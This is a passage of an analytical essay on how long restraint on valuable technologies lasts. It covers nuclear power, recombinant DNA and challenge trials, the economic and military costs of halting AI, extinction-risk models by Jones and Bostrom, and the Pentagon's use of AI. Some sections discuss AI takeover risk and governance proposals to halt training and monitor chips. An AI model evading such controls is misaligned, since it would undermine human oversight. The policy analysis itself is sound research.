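| Ukrainian reactors; Chernobyl, 1986 | Fuel that was cheap until the Soviet Union broke up | The whole economy | Moratorium on new reactors, 3 years | Energy became scarce | Yes |
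| Japanese reactors; Fukushima, 2011 | Imported gas | Households | Shutdown; most reactors still off after 15 years | Some reactors passed safety reviews | No |
| German reactors; Fukushima, 2011 | Coal, imports and renewables | People breathing polluted air | Phase-out, completed in 2023 | Still in force | No |
| Leaded petrol; workers' deaths, 1924 | Alcohol and benzol blends | The additive's makers | Voluntary halt, about 9 months | Makers resumed sales after a short health study | No |
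| CFCs; ozone hole, 1985 | Few at first, good ones within a decade | Producers and users | Treaty, 39 years so far | Still in force | Yes |
| Deep-water drilling; Gulf spill, 2010 | Imported oil, but no other work for rig crews | Gulf workers and suppliers | Halt, under 5 months | New safety rules, and pressure over jobs | Partly |
| Poison gas; First World War | Explosives and incendiary weapons | Armies | Ban on use since 1925 | In force, but broken against people who could not retaliate | Partly |
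| Submarine attacks on merchant ships; First World War | None for Germany | Navies with weak surface fleets | Treaty rules, 3 years | War began | Yes |
| Finnish landmines; civilian casualties | Drones, anti-tank mines and other charges | The army | Treaty membership, 14 years | The Russian threat grew | Yes |

Five cases fit the idea that economic value and substitutes affect how long restraint lasts, three fit partly and three do not. Italy gave up little when it voted, but its restraint outlasted years of expensive fuel. The drilling halt had an end date from the start. Fear of retaliation explains the ban on gas at least as well as the weapon's limited usefulness does.

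In the three cases that don't fit, the losses to the people who could end restraint were out of proportion to the losses to society. The makers of leaded petrol could resume sales whenever they liked and expected to lose a growing market, although motorists would have lost little. In Japan, the prefecture whose consent mattered did not pay for the imported gas. In Germany, most of the harm was early deaths that nobody could trace to a reactor closure, so it put little pressure on voters or politicians.

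All three would fit a revised claim that restraint erodes when the people who can end it notice what they themselves lose by it. But the revision is based on these failures, so they can't also serve as evidence for it.

### Restraint that gave up very large benefits

The research group behind AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for technologies that somebody had strong reasons to pursue but did not, because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Besides nuclear power, it studied solar geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the value forgone:

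| Technology | Money | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | No estimate |
| Challenge trials for Covid vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Nuclear power, in countries that resisted it | $1 billion to $10 billion a year | 1,000 to 10,000 a year |

If these figures are right, the original claim is in trouble, because people went without something extremely valuable and had no equally good substitute.

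Challenge trials are the more serious counterexample. Ordinary trials are normally a tolerable substitute, but in 2020 every month of waiting meant many more deaths. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that challenge trials would have brought vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. If each death meant ten lost years of life, that is 72,000 to 576,000 lives, which is roughly in line with AI Impacts' estimate. Yet nobody ran a challenge trial of a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way.

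Restraint therefore held even as the losses from it rose sharply. But the trials had also become more dangerous, since volunteers would have faced a new disease with few treatments, and the emergency left little time to change the rules. Restraint on challenge trials has never been complete. AI Impacts counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, and PharmaVoice reports that about 30 now begin each year, or 2 percent of infectious disease trials.

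Geoengineering is weaker evidence because most of its benefit lies in the future. AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has deployed it, given that warming has not yet become very costly. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, goes further and calls the effects of climate change on societies so far "marginal".

The lack of research is harder to explain. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke what AI Impacts describes as a taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50. But most climate scientists remained opposed, funding was scarce, and environmental groups helped block the two outdoor experiments that researchers had attempted since 2010. A startup still released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions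 To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*.

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that no single actor could have captured most of the value. It estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering after costs, which is between a thousandth and a hundredth of the benefit to the world. A coastal city could build levees for no more than geoengineering would cost, and an oil company would gain only marginally. So no actor in these cases stood to gain a trillion dollars.

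These cases therefore count against the original claim but are compatible with the revised one. To refute the revised claim, we would need a case in which decision-makers knew that they themselves were giving up a great deal and still held back for decades.

### Technologies that never got built

Matthijs Maas's survey in Verfassungsblog lists many more candidates, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust" for use as a weapon, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has since compiled a list of about 160 cases, many of which still need investigation.

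An obvious objection is that many of these technologies were unpromising anyway. It is hard to think of a target that would have needed Teller's bomb. A nuclear-powered bomber would have had to carry a heavy reactor and shielding, and long-range missiles could do its job better. Maas partly attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation.

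Maas accepts that people dropped some of the technologies because they looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant. A redundant technology has a good substitute, so the claim predicts those cases. In a few others, Maas finds that people held back because of real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. These are the cases worth studying, but nobody has yet counted how many of the 160 there are.

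The way researchers find cases also biases the record. AI Impacts and Maas both looked for cases of restraint, so they found them. Suppose governments tried to restrain 100 technologies that were costly to give up and 100 that were cheap to give up, and restraint lasted for 10 of the costly ones and 60 of the cheap ones. Cost would then matter a great deal. But someone who collected only the costly cases where restraint lasted would have ten examples and would not know about the 90 where it didn't.

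The eleven cases in the first table have a similar problem. Each began with an alarm that led to some restraint, so the table leaves out disasters that led to almost no restraint. For example, the worst dam failure killed about 200,000 people, according to AI Impacts, and countries kept building dams.

Other biases make restraint look rarer than it is. Maas points out that weapons that escape control become famous, while those that never got past the design stage are barely mentioned or leave no public record. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that long pauses are fairly normal for technologies that sound frightening, though it acknowledges that most technologies never face a ban. Most of its evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, which is little help in judging whether restraint could last for centuries.

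Restraint can also make its own cost look small. Technologies usually become cheaper as people build more of them. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent, then five doublings cut it to

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent

of its starting level. A technology halted before those five doublings will look three times as expensive as it could have been. AI Impacts thinks that something like this happened to nuclear power after about 1970. A historian who compares prices decades later will then find that restraint lasted where it cost little, even if the low cost was a result of the restraint.

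### The recombinant DNA pause

Researchers may disagree about why restraint ended even when they know exactly when it did. The clearest example is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, and some feared they might accidentally make a common gut bacterium that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer.

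In July 1974, although nobody had been harmed, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to pause the experiments that worried them most. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules.

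The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued the rules in July 1976. The required precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers, depending on the experiment. For some work, scientists had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for some experiments with the bacterial strain that about 80 percent of studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). By about 1982 few of the rules remained.

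The technology had become much more valuable in the meantime. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the halt (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded Genentech in 1976. In September 1978 its scientists and their partners got bacteria to produce human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech. The NIH started relaxing its rules soon afterwards.

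Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, interprets this history as an erosion of restraint and argues that governments, companies and scientists settled the controversy by asserting their interests, without resolving the technical problems.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, describes what happened as closer to a justified lifting of the rules. In his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, Walters says that the committee revised the rules in light of new data and that the research turned out to pose no unique danger. He estimates that the episode set the field back two or three years at most.

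The order in which the rules were relaxed does not show whether safety evidence or demand from laboratories drove the change. The strain covered by the 1980 relaxation was unlikely to colonise the human gut, which made it a reasonable place to start on the evidence, but it was also the strain that most laboratories wanted to use. Walters notes that other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, but they might have been responding to the same data or to the fear of falling behind.

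Two details suggest that lifting the restrictions was justified. Biologists had discovered that the genes of animals and plants are interrupted by stretches of DNA called introns, which bacteria apparently cannot process. A bacterium that picked up a natural animal gene was therefore less likely to make anything harmful from it, and Yi reports that the NIH took this new evidence into account. Also, Genentech, the company closest to selling a product, had less need for the rules on natural genes to be relaxed, because it had made its insulin gene artificially, partly to avoid them.

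Lifting the restrictions was probably mostly justified, and commercial pressure probably sped it up. Fifty years without a known outbreak support the decision, but they don't prove that officials had good enough evidence in 1978. The makers of leaded petrol could also point to a lack of visible harm among the public in 1926.

Restraint on research can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. Fredrickson observes that the strict limits agreed at Asilomar made it harder to find out how large the risks were. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but this is difficult to show without experiments. Such restraint may last a long time without anyone weighing its drawbacks.

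### Other explanations

Dread, a popular alternative to cost as an explanation for restraint, predicts the start of restraint better than its length. It helps explain why nuclear accidents are much more infamous than dam failures. However, France and Italy reacted very differently to the same accident at Chernobyl. Submarine warfare horrified the public, but the rules against it collapsed as soon as war began. The ozone hole was invisible and no individual death could be traced to it, yet the restraint that followed has lasted for decades.

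Whether outsiders can see the technology matters more for enforcement. AI Impacts notes that a company can't build a reactor without people noticing early on, whereas recombinant DNA experiments are easy to hide. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using material that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that the university investigated only after rumours spread. Visibility deters secret cheating, but it can't stop a government from openly giving up restraint, as Finland did.

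Regulators' incentives may be more important. The bias towards avoiding blame that AI Impacts describes fits challenge trials well, because the ethics boards that review them gain nothing from a faster vaccine. By contrast, the NIH funded the research it regulated, and the Interior Department leased out the seabed where it had halted drilling. Both had their own reasons to want the activity to resume, and both relaxed their restrictions fairly quickly. A few examples can't establish the pattern, but it would be easy to check in other cases because regulators' duties are public.

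Organised interests are harder to treat as a separate explanation, because people organise around what they stand to lose. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* contends that the current nuclear revival "almost exclusively serves the demands for AI power" and that governments are discarding safety standards to meet them. That is exaggerated for the world as a whole, since more than half of the reactors under construction are in China. It is more plausible in the United States, where technology companies have signed contracts for the output of closed plants. But those companies are lobbying and paying because they need the electricity, so economic need and political influence both favour the revival.

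A reader's comment on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* suggests that how soon the benefits arrive matters too. A politician who blocks a reactor gives up electricity that would have arrived a decade later, when somebody else would probably be in office. The model introduced at the start leaves this out, because it counts only the cost in each year.

### How much eleven cases can establish

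Even if the three partial fits counted as full ones, the original claim would fit only eight of the eleven cases. Tossing a coin for each case would do at least as well about 11 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because five of the cases are about nuclear power and the judgements in the last column were made after the outcomes were known.

Although the sample is small, the cases of Germany and Japan are enough to show that the cost to society does not by itself determine how long restraint lasts. But the sample can't be used to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that restraint on a very valuable technology will last ten years.

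The cases in which the cost of restraint changed are more informative than the totals. Restraint became much more expensive for Ukraine after 1991, for Belgium and Finland in 2022, and for Japan's coal policy in 2026. It weakened each time, after anywhere from a few weeks to almost four years. Cheating on CFC-11 may belong with these cases, although it seems to have begun slightly before the substitute became scarce. Restraint held in other cases. Germany closed its last reactors despite the gas crisis, Japan did not restart its own any faster, and medical researchers did not turn to challenge trials in time to speed up the first Covid vaccines. Cost clearly affects how long restraint lasts, but there are enough exceptions that it is not a reliable guide on its own.

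A fairer test would use cases whose outcomes are still unknown, because the claim can't have been fitted to them. If the claim is right and energy remains expensive, we should expect Spain to postpone the reactor closure due in 2027 and Taiwan to move to reopen the plant it closed in 2025. If both countries keep to their closures through several years of high prices, both predictions will have been wrong.

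## What halting AI would cost the economy

No country has yet given up AI, so any figure for the cost is an estimate. The cost depends first on which activity stops. A government could forbid companies to train more capable models (build them from data and computation), to release new ones, or to run existing ones, which is called *inference*. Only the last ban would take away AI that people already use, much like closing an old nuclear reactor rather than forgoing a new one.

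### What would replace AI under each kind of halt

Each kind of halt has a different substitute, and the cost of the halt depends on how much worse that substitute is. The last column of the table is a rough judgement because nobody has measured these differences.

| What stops | Nearest substitute | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Training of more capable models | Today's models | Equal at first, then further behind each year |
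| Release of new models | The last models released | Behind by as long as the release is late |
| Use of existing models | Older software, narrower AI and human labour | Close for some tasks, very poor for others |

A training halt costs users almost nothing on the first day. Suppose that without a halt the yearly value of AI would grow by 40 percent a year, and that with one it would still grow by 20 percent, because people would keep finding new uses for the old models. Both rates are invented. If the value starts at 100, the gap widens quickly:

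| Years into the halt | Value without a halt | Value with a halt | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 120 | 14 percent |
| 3 | 274 | 173 | 37 percent |
| 5 | 538 | 249 | 54 percent |

In the model introduced at the start, a cost that began low but grew quickly shortened restraint from about 30 years to about 6.

A halt on releases costs users less, provided it is short. If AI's value grew by 40 percent a year entirely because of new models, people who always got them six months late would get about 15 percent less value at any moment. But the company could still run the unreleased model internally. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. The public would then go without the new model while much of the danger remained inside the company.

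A halt on use is the most expensive at first, but its cost is easy to overstate because people give AI many jobs that they would never have paid a person to do. If AI does for $10 what a person does for $100, the apparent saving is $90 a job. By Leunig's calculation for railroads, the true gain from a price fall of this size may be only about 26 percent of the apparent saving. That estimate would be too low for a firm that had already dismissed the people who did the work, since it would have to find and train replacements.

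### Value delivered and value expected

The firmest figures on AI are for what companies spend, which indicates what they expect to earn. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year. Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

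A rough calculation shows how much income such an investment requires. If $730 billion of equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10 percent, it has to earn

730 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $193 billion

a year, after running costs. That is what one year's investment must earn, and the companies have been investing more each year.

If companies stopped building data centres, other industries could eventually use the electricity, engineers and building crews, so the investment itself is not a benefit that a halt would destroy. In the short run, though, builders and chip makers would lose their main source of new work, much as rig crews did in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

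AI already produces some economic value, since customers are paying for it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft both reported strong growth in cloud computing in October 2026. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) links this growth to demand for AI. Microsoft cut its investment forecast by $5 billion that month because outside suppliers delivered late, according to Fitzgerald, so the cut is not a sign of weak demand.

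The Bank of England says the boom in AI investment is also supporting growth worldwide (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). But building a data centre adds to a country's output whether or not the AI inside it proves useful, so this growth is not evidence that AI has made people more productive.

Much of the value at stake is still only expected, and companies have borrowed heavily against it. Morningstar reports that the Bank of England estimates the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all bonds from financially sound companies. The Bank puts their existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment at slightly more than $4 trillion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*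 (2026).

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026 even though AI models had not become any less useful, which showed how uncertain these expectations are. According to Now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), the Bank of England attributed a sharp drop in share prices to worries about the prospects of AI companies.

A standard formula shows why a small change in expected growth can move share prices so much. If a company's profits grow forever at a rate g and investors want a return of r, its shares are worth its yearly profit divided by (r − g). With r at 8 percent and g at 5 percent, the shares are worth 33 times the yearly profit. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4 percent, the shares are worth 25 times, a quarter less. Now Finance reports that after the fall, the Bank of England still considered shares expensive on some measures and thought that prices depended heavily on whether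 technology companies earn the profits people expect from AI.

Share prices are also a poor measure of what a halt would cost, because they already reflect investors' guesses about whether one will happen. If investors thought a halt likely before the government announced it, prices would fall by less than its full cost.

The losses from a training halt would fall first on shareholders and lenders, a relatively small and influential group who would see the loss on the day of the announcement. A government might then end the halt to prevent a financial crisis, even if the public did not yet miss the models the halt had prevented.

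### Dependence on AI

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The paper asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI would still be able to. One way they could lose that ability is by becoming dependent on AI. As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most noticeable harms of restraint grow, even though Barnett thinks the danger of continuing would probably outweigh them. Investors also make restraint harder by building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI, which would make restraint easier.

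The nuclear cases support the argument that dependence makes a technology harder to give up. Italy had few reactors and gave them up soon after its referendum. Sweden relied on nuclear power much more and was still running most of its reactors when its deadline for closing them passed.

However, dependence on today's models mainly makes it expensive to stop using them. If only training stopped, a hospital could keep using the model it already relies on. A training halt would be expensive because some investments can be repaid only by better models, and those losses would fall on different people from the users.

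Under Barnett's proposal, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training cheaper. Existing models would keep running, which would reduce the ban's economic cost and make it politically easier. Companies could also use the chips freed from training to run those models more cheaply, or for longer on each problem, so investors would not lose everything.

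The limit on computation would have to be lowered regularly. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At a factor of 10, a limit that blocks a dangerous model today would have to be 1,000 times lower in three years to block an equally capable one. Restrictions on research would slow these improvements, but they would also hold back useful AI.

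A more serious difficulty is that the plan assumes existing models are safe to run. After an AI attack, a government would first want to stop the model that carried it out, and perhaps every model like it. Barnett notes that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. A ban on use is therefore much harder to enforce than a ban on training. If countries did not trust each other's monitoring, they might have to switch their chips off, and everyone would lose the models they already had. That would cost the economy much more than a halt to training alone.

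Governments could limit the loss by going back to an older generation of models that they considered safe. If better models raise AI's value by 40 percent a year, going back to last year's would lose about 29 percent of the current value instead of all of it.

### Whether narrower systems could do the work

Another way to make restraint cheaper would be to stop only AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and allow those built for particular jobs. Aguirre proposed this kind of restriction in 2025, hoping that "tool AI" could provide much of what people wanted from the prohibited systems. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, agrees that there may be many harmless applications, but guesses that the sacrifice would be larger than supporters of such proposals hope. Anthropic would lose business under such a rule, although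 Carlsmith supports restraint when safety requires it.

Carlsmith gives no numbers for this, but a formula in Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, shows how the guess could be right. It treats the economy as a large set of tasks that all need doing, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. Suppose AI can do unlimited amounts of some tasks, and a fraction f remains for people. Output then rises by a factor of

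f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that shows how poorly one task substitutes for another. With ρ = −1, a value Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, the factor is 1/f². Workers move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the effort on each by 1/f, and the tasks that AI has taken over no longer hold anything up, which accounts for the other 1/f.

If narrow systems could do half of all tasks, output would be 4 times as high. If general systems could do 90 percent, it would be 100 times as high, and narrow systems would provide about 3 percent of that gain. But if narrow systems could do 5 percent of tasks and general systems 10 percent, output would rise by 11 percent and 23 percent respectively, so narrow systems would provide almost half of the gain from general ones.

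These figures exaggerate the gains, because no AI can do unlimited amounts of anything. Erdil and Besiroglu also rely less on this argument than on their others. The pattern is more believable than the figures themselves. Narrow systems may be a reasonable substitute for general ones while AI does a small part of the world's work, but a poor one once general systems could do most of it. A rule that allowed only narrow systems would therefore be easiest to keep in its early years.

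### How much danger extra income is worth

Even an enormous economic cost might be worth paying to avoid extinction. The economist Charles Jones built a simple model of this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the model, using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a small chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years to use it. After T years at growth rate g, consumption rises from c₀ to c₀·exp(gT), and the chance of survival falls to exp(−δT).

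Whether to continue with AI depends on how much people value a year of life. Jones puts this at about $250,000 for an American, roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. If δ is 1 percent, another year of AI costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. The gain is 10 percent of a year's consumption, so AI is worth continuing. If δ is 2 percent, the cost rises to 12 percent, more than the gain, and society should stop at once.

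As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each further rise in income, so at some point it is best to halt AI. That point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with γ. The table gives Jones's results for δ = 1 percent.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
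| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

With γ = 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. With γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. In Jones's version, wellbeing equals 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's average American level counts as 1. An average American therefore has a wellbeing of 6, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, a gain of one sixth, which is too little to justify a large risk of death.

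In a second version of the model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts AI. With γ = 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year, and up to 7.1 percent for infinite income. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit for 10 percent growth would rise to 29 percent. The limit is so much higher because longer lives offset the risk of death directly, while extra income adds little to an already comfortable life.

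Jones says the values of δ are made up, and the optimal time to run AI in the first model can fall from 40 years to zero when δ rises from 1 to 2 percent. An AI attack could easily change people's estimates of δ by that much. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In it, a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, so they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

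The model describes what a society should do, which may differ from what it will do. If γ is 2 or more, as much of economics assumes, and people continue to believe that AI has a serious chance of killing everyone, society should keep a halt in place even if it costs a great deal of income. If governments lifted it quickly without evidence that AI had become safer, they would probably be responding to companies and investors losing money, or to foreign competition. Jones also notes that poor people gain more from extra income and would accept more risk for it, so rich and poor countries could reasonably disagree about when to stop.

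### The people who would die waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that delaying AI does a harm that matters more than lost money, because it leaves people to die of diseases that AI might cure. About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

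In the simplest calculation, people alive today have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is so low that life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it instead kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

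Waiting could make AI safer, so Bostrom does not conclude that society should launch at a 97 percent risk. In the more detailed versions of his analysis, waiting is worthwhile as long as the danger falls faster than people die of other causes. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and is often a short pause just before launch, when researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom considers only people already alive, and acknowledges that other considerations matter.

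Carlsmith calls leaving out future generations "a morally glaring omission", but accepts that delay also does harm. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. To be worthwhile, another year of delay must therefore reduce the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations receive. Carlsmith thinks researchers could achieve this for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. The two philosophers therefore agree that some delay is worthwhile and that what happens during it matters more than its length. A halt that also stopped safety research would bring the harms of delay and few of the benefits.

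Deaths from delayed treatments might do little to shorten a halt, even if there were many, because nobody can name the people whom an uninvented treatment would have saved. Nobody could name the people whom challenge trials for Covid vaccines might have saved, either. Pressure to end the halt would be stronger if AI had already produced a treatment and the halt took it away from patients who knew they needed it.

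Bostrom also lists harms that a halt could cause, including a recession and a shift of AI work into secret or military projects. If chips and methods kept improving during the halt, AI could advance abruptly once it ended. That jump would recover some of the lost economic value, just as oil left in the ground can still be sold later, but it would also leave people less time to notice new dangers.

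### Britain's failed bans on exporting machinery

Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that regulation would hold back AI for decades if AI could do most human work, because the gains would be too large to give up. Their evidence comes from earlier technologies that transformed production. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned the export of important machines and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, by which time the government had repealed the bans as futile.

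The comparison is weaker than it looks because British factories used the machines as fast as they could, and the government only wanted to keep them from foreign competitors. People who bought smuggled spinning machines did not fear that the machines would escape human control. The bans therefore show how hard it is for one country to keep a profitable technology to itself, but they provide little evidence of how long a frightened society would go without one.

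The technologies also spread differently. A skilled worker who remembered a design could help build a textile machine abroad, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that only a few factories can make. Barnett considers this a main reason why restraint on training is still possible. A finished model is much easier to smuggle than a machine, since even the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. The British example is therefore a better warning about bans on using AI than about bans on training it.

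It is also unclear how badly the bans failed. They lasted about 60 years, and we don't know how much sooner other countries would have industrialised without them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could delay AI's economic effects. Even a ten-year delay would be a success if researchers used it to make AI safe.

Resistance to machines within Britain is a closer parallel, because some Britons wanted their own country to stop using them. In the 1810s the Luddites, mostly skilled textile workers, broke into workshops at night and smashed the machines that threatened their trade. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* reports that the government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The industry employed up to a million people, but no more than a few thousand were ever active Luddites, and most of the public stood to gain from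 cheaper cloth.

Transformer predicts that resistance to AI will fail for similar reasons, but notes that AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who outnumber the Luddites and have far more political influence. Their labour is the substitute for many uses of AI, so they would be paid more if a halt continued, just as coal miners gained when countries stopped building reactors. If many of them had lost their jobs to AI before an attack, a halt could have millions of determined defenders. If they had instead kept their jobs and come to rely on AI to do them, they would be more likely to want AI back.

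## Military value and rivalry between states

A country that halts AI loses income whatever other countries do. But how much military strength it loses depends on whether its rivals halt too, as with earlier weapons.

### What armed forces use AI for

The American armed forces mostly use AI to work through information faster than people can. They use it to target weapons, plan operations, handle classified material and analyse information, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026). Pentagon staff also used AI widely to write software. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research, has mentioned using AI to forecast how a conflict might develop and what forces would need.

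Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that American forces used it in January's raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude could not fire weapons itself. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, describes it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software.

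One such piece of software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps officers plan strikes. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). If those people worked 40-hour weeks, the planning time fell from 4,000 hours of work to four. However, Sankar's company sells the system, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to check that each target has been identified correctly.

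That check failed on the first day of the war, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, including at least 123 children. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it.

How far AI was to blame is still in dispute. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, also named flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises those findings,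 but its headline overstates them. The Pentagon had not published its review by late November. Sankar denies that AI picks targets, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Even if both are right, Maven could have contributed, because a person can approve a recommendation without checking it properly.

U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This safety measure makes the military more dependent on the technology involved in the error. More checking may well be the right remedy for outdated records, but the response also suggests that commanders at war will look for almost any fix that lets them keep a tool this useful.

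### Replacing one company's model

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how easily an army can replace a single model. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that it wanted to do neither, but would not accept a supplier's limits on lawful uses.

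On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3. On March 6, the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days, or by September 2, according to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

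People who knew the systems disagreed about how long replacement would take. Some of Defense One's sources said three months or more, and others said a year or longer. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Installing a different model is quick, but it takes longer to get security approvals, rebuild the automated tasks that staff had designed around Claude, and learn what mistakes the new model tends to make.

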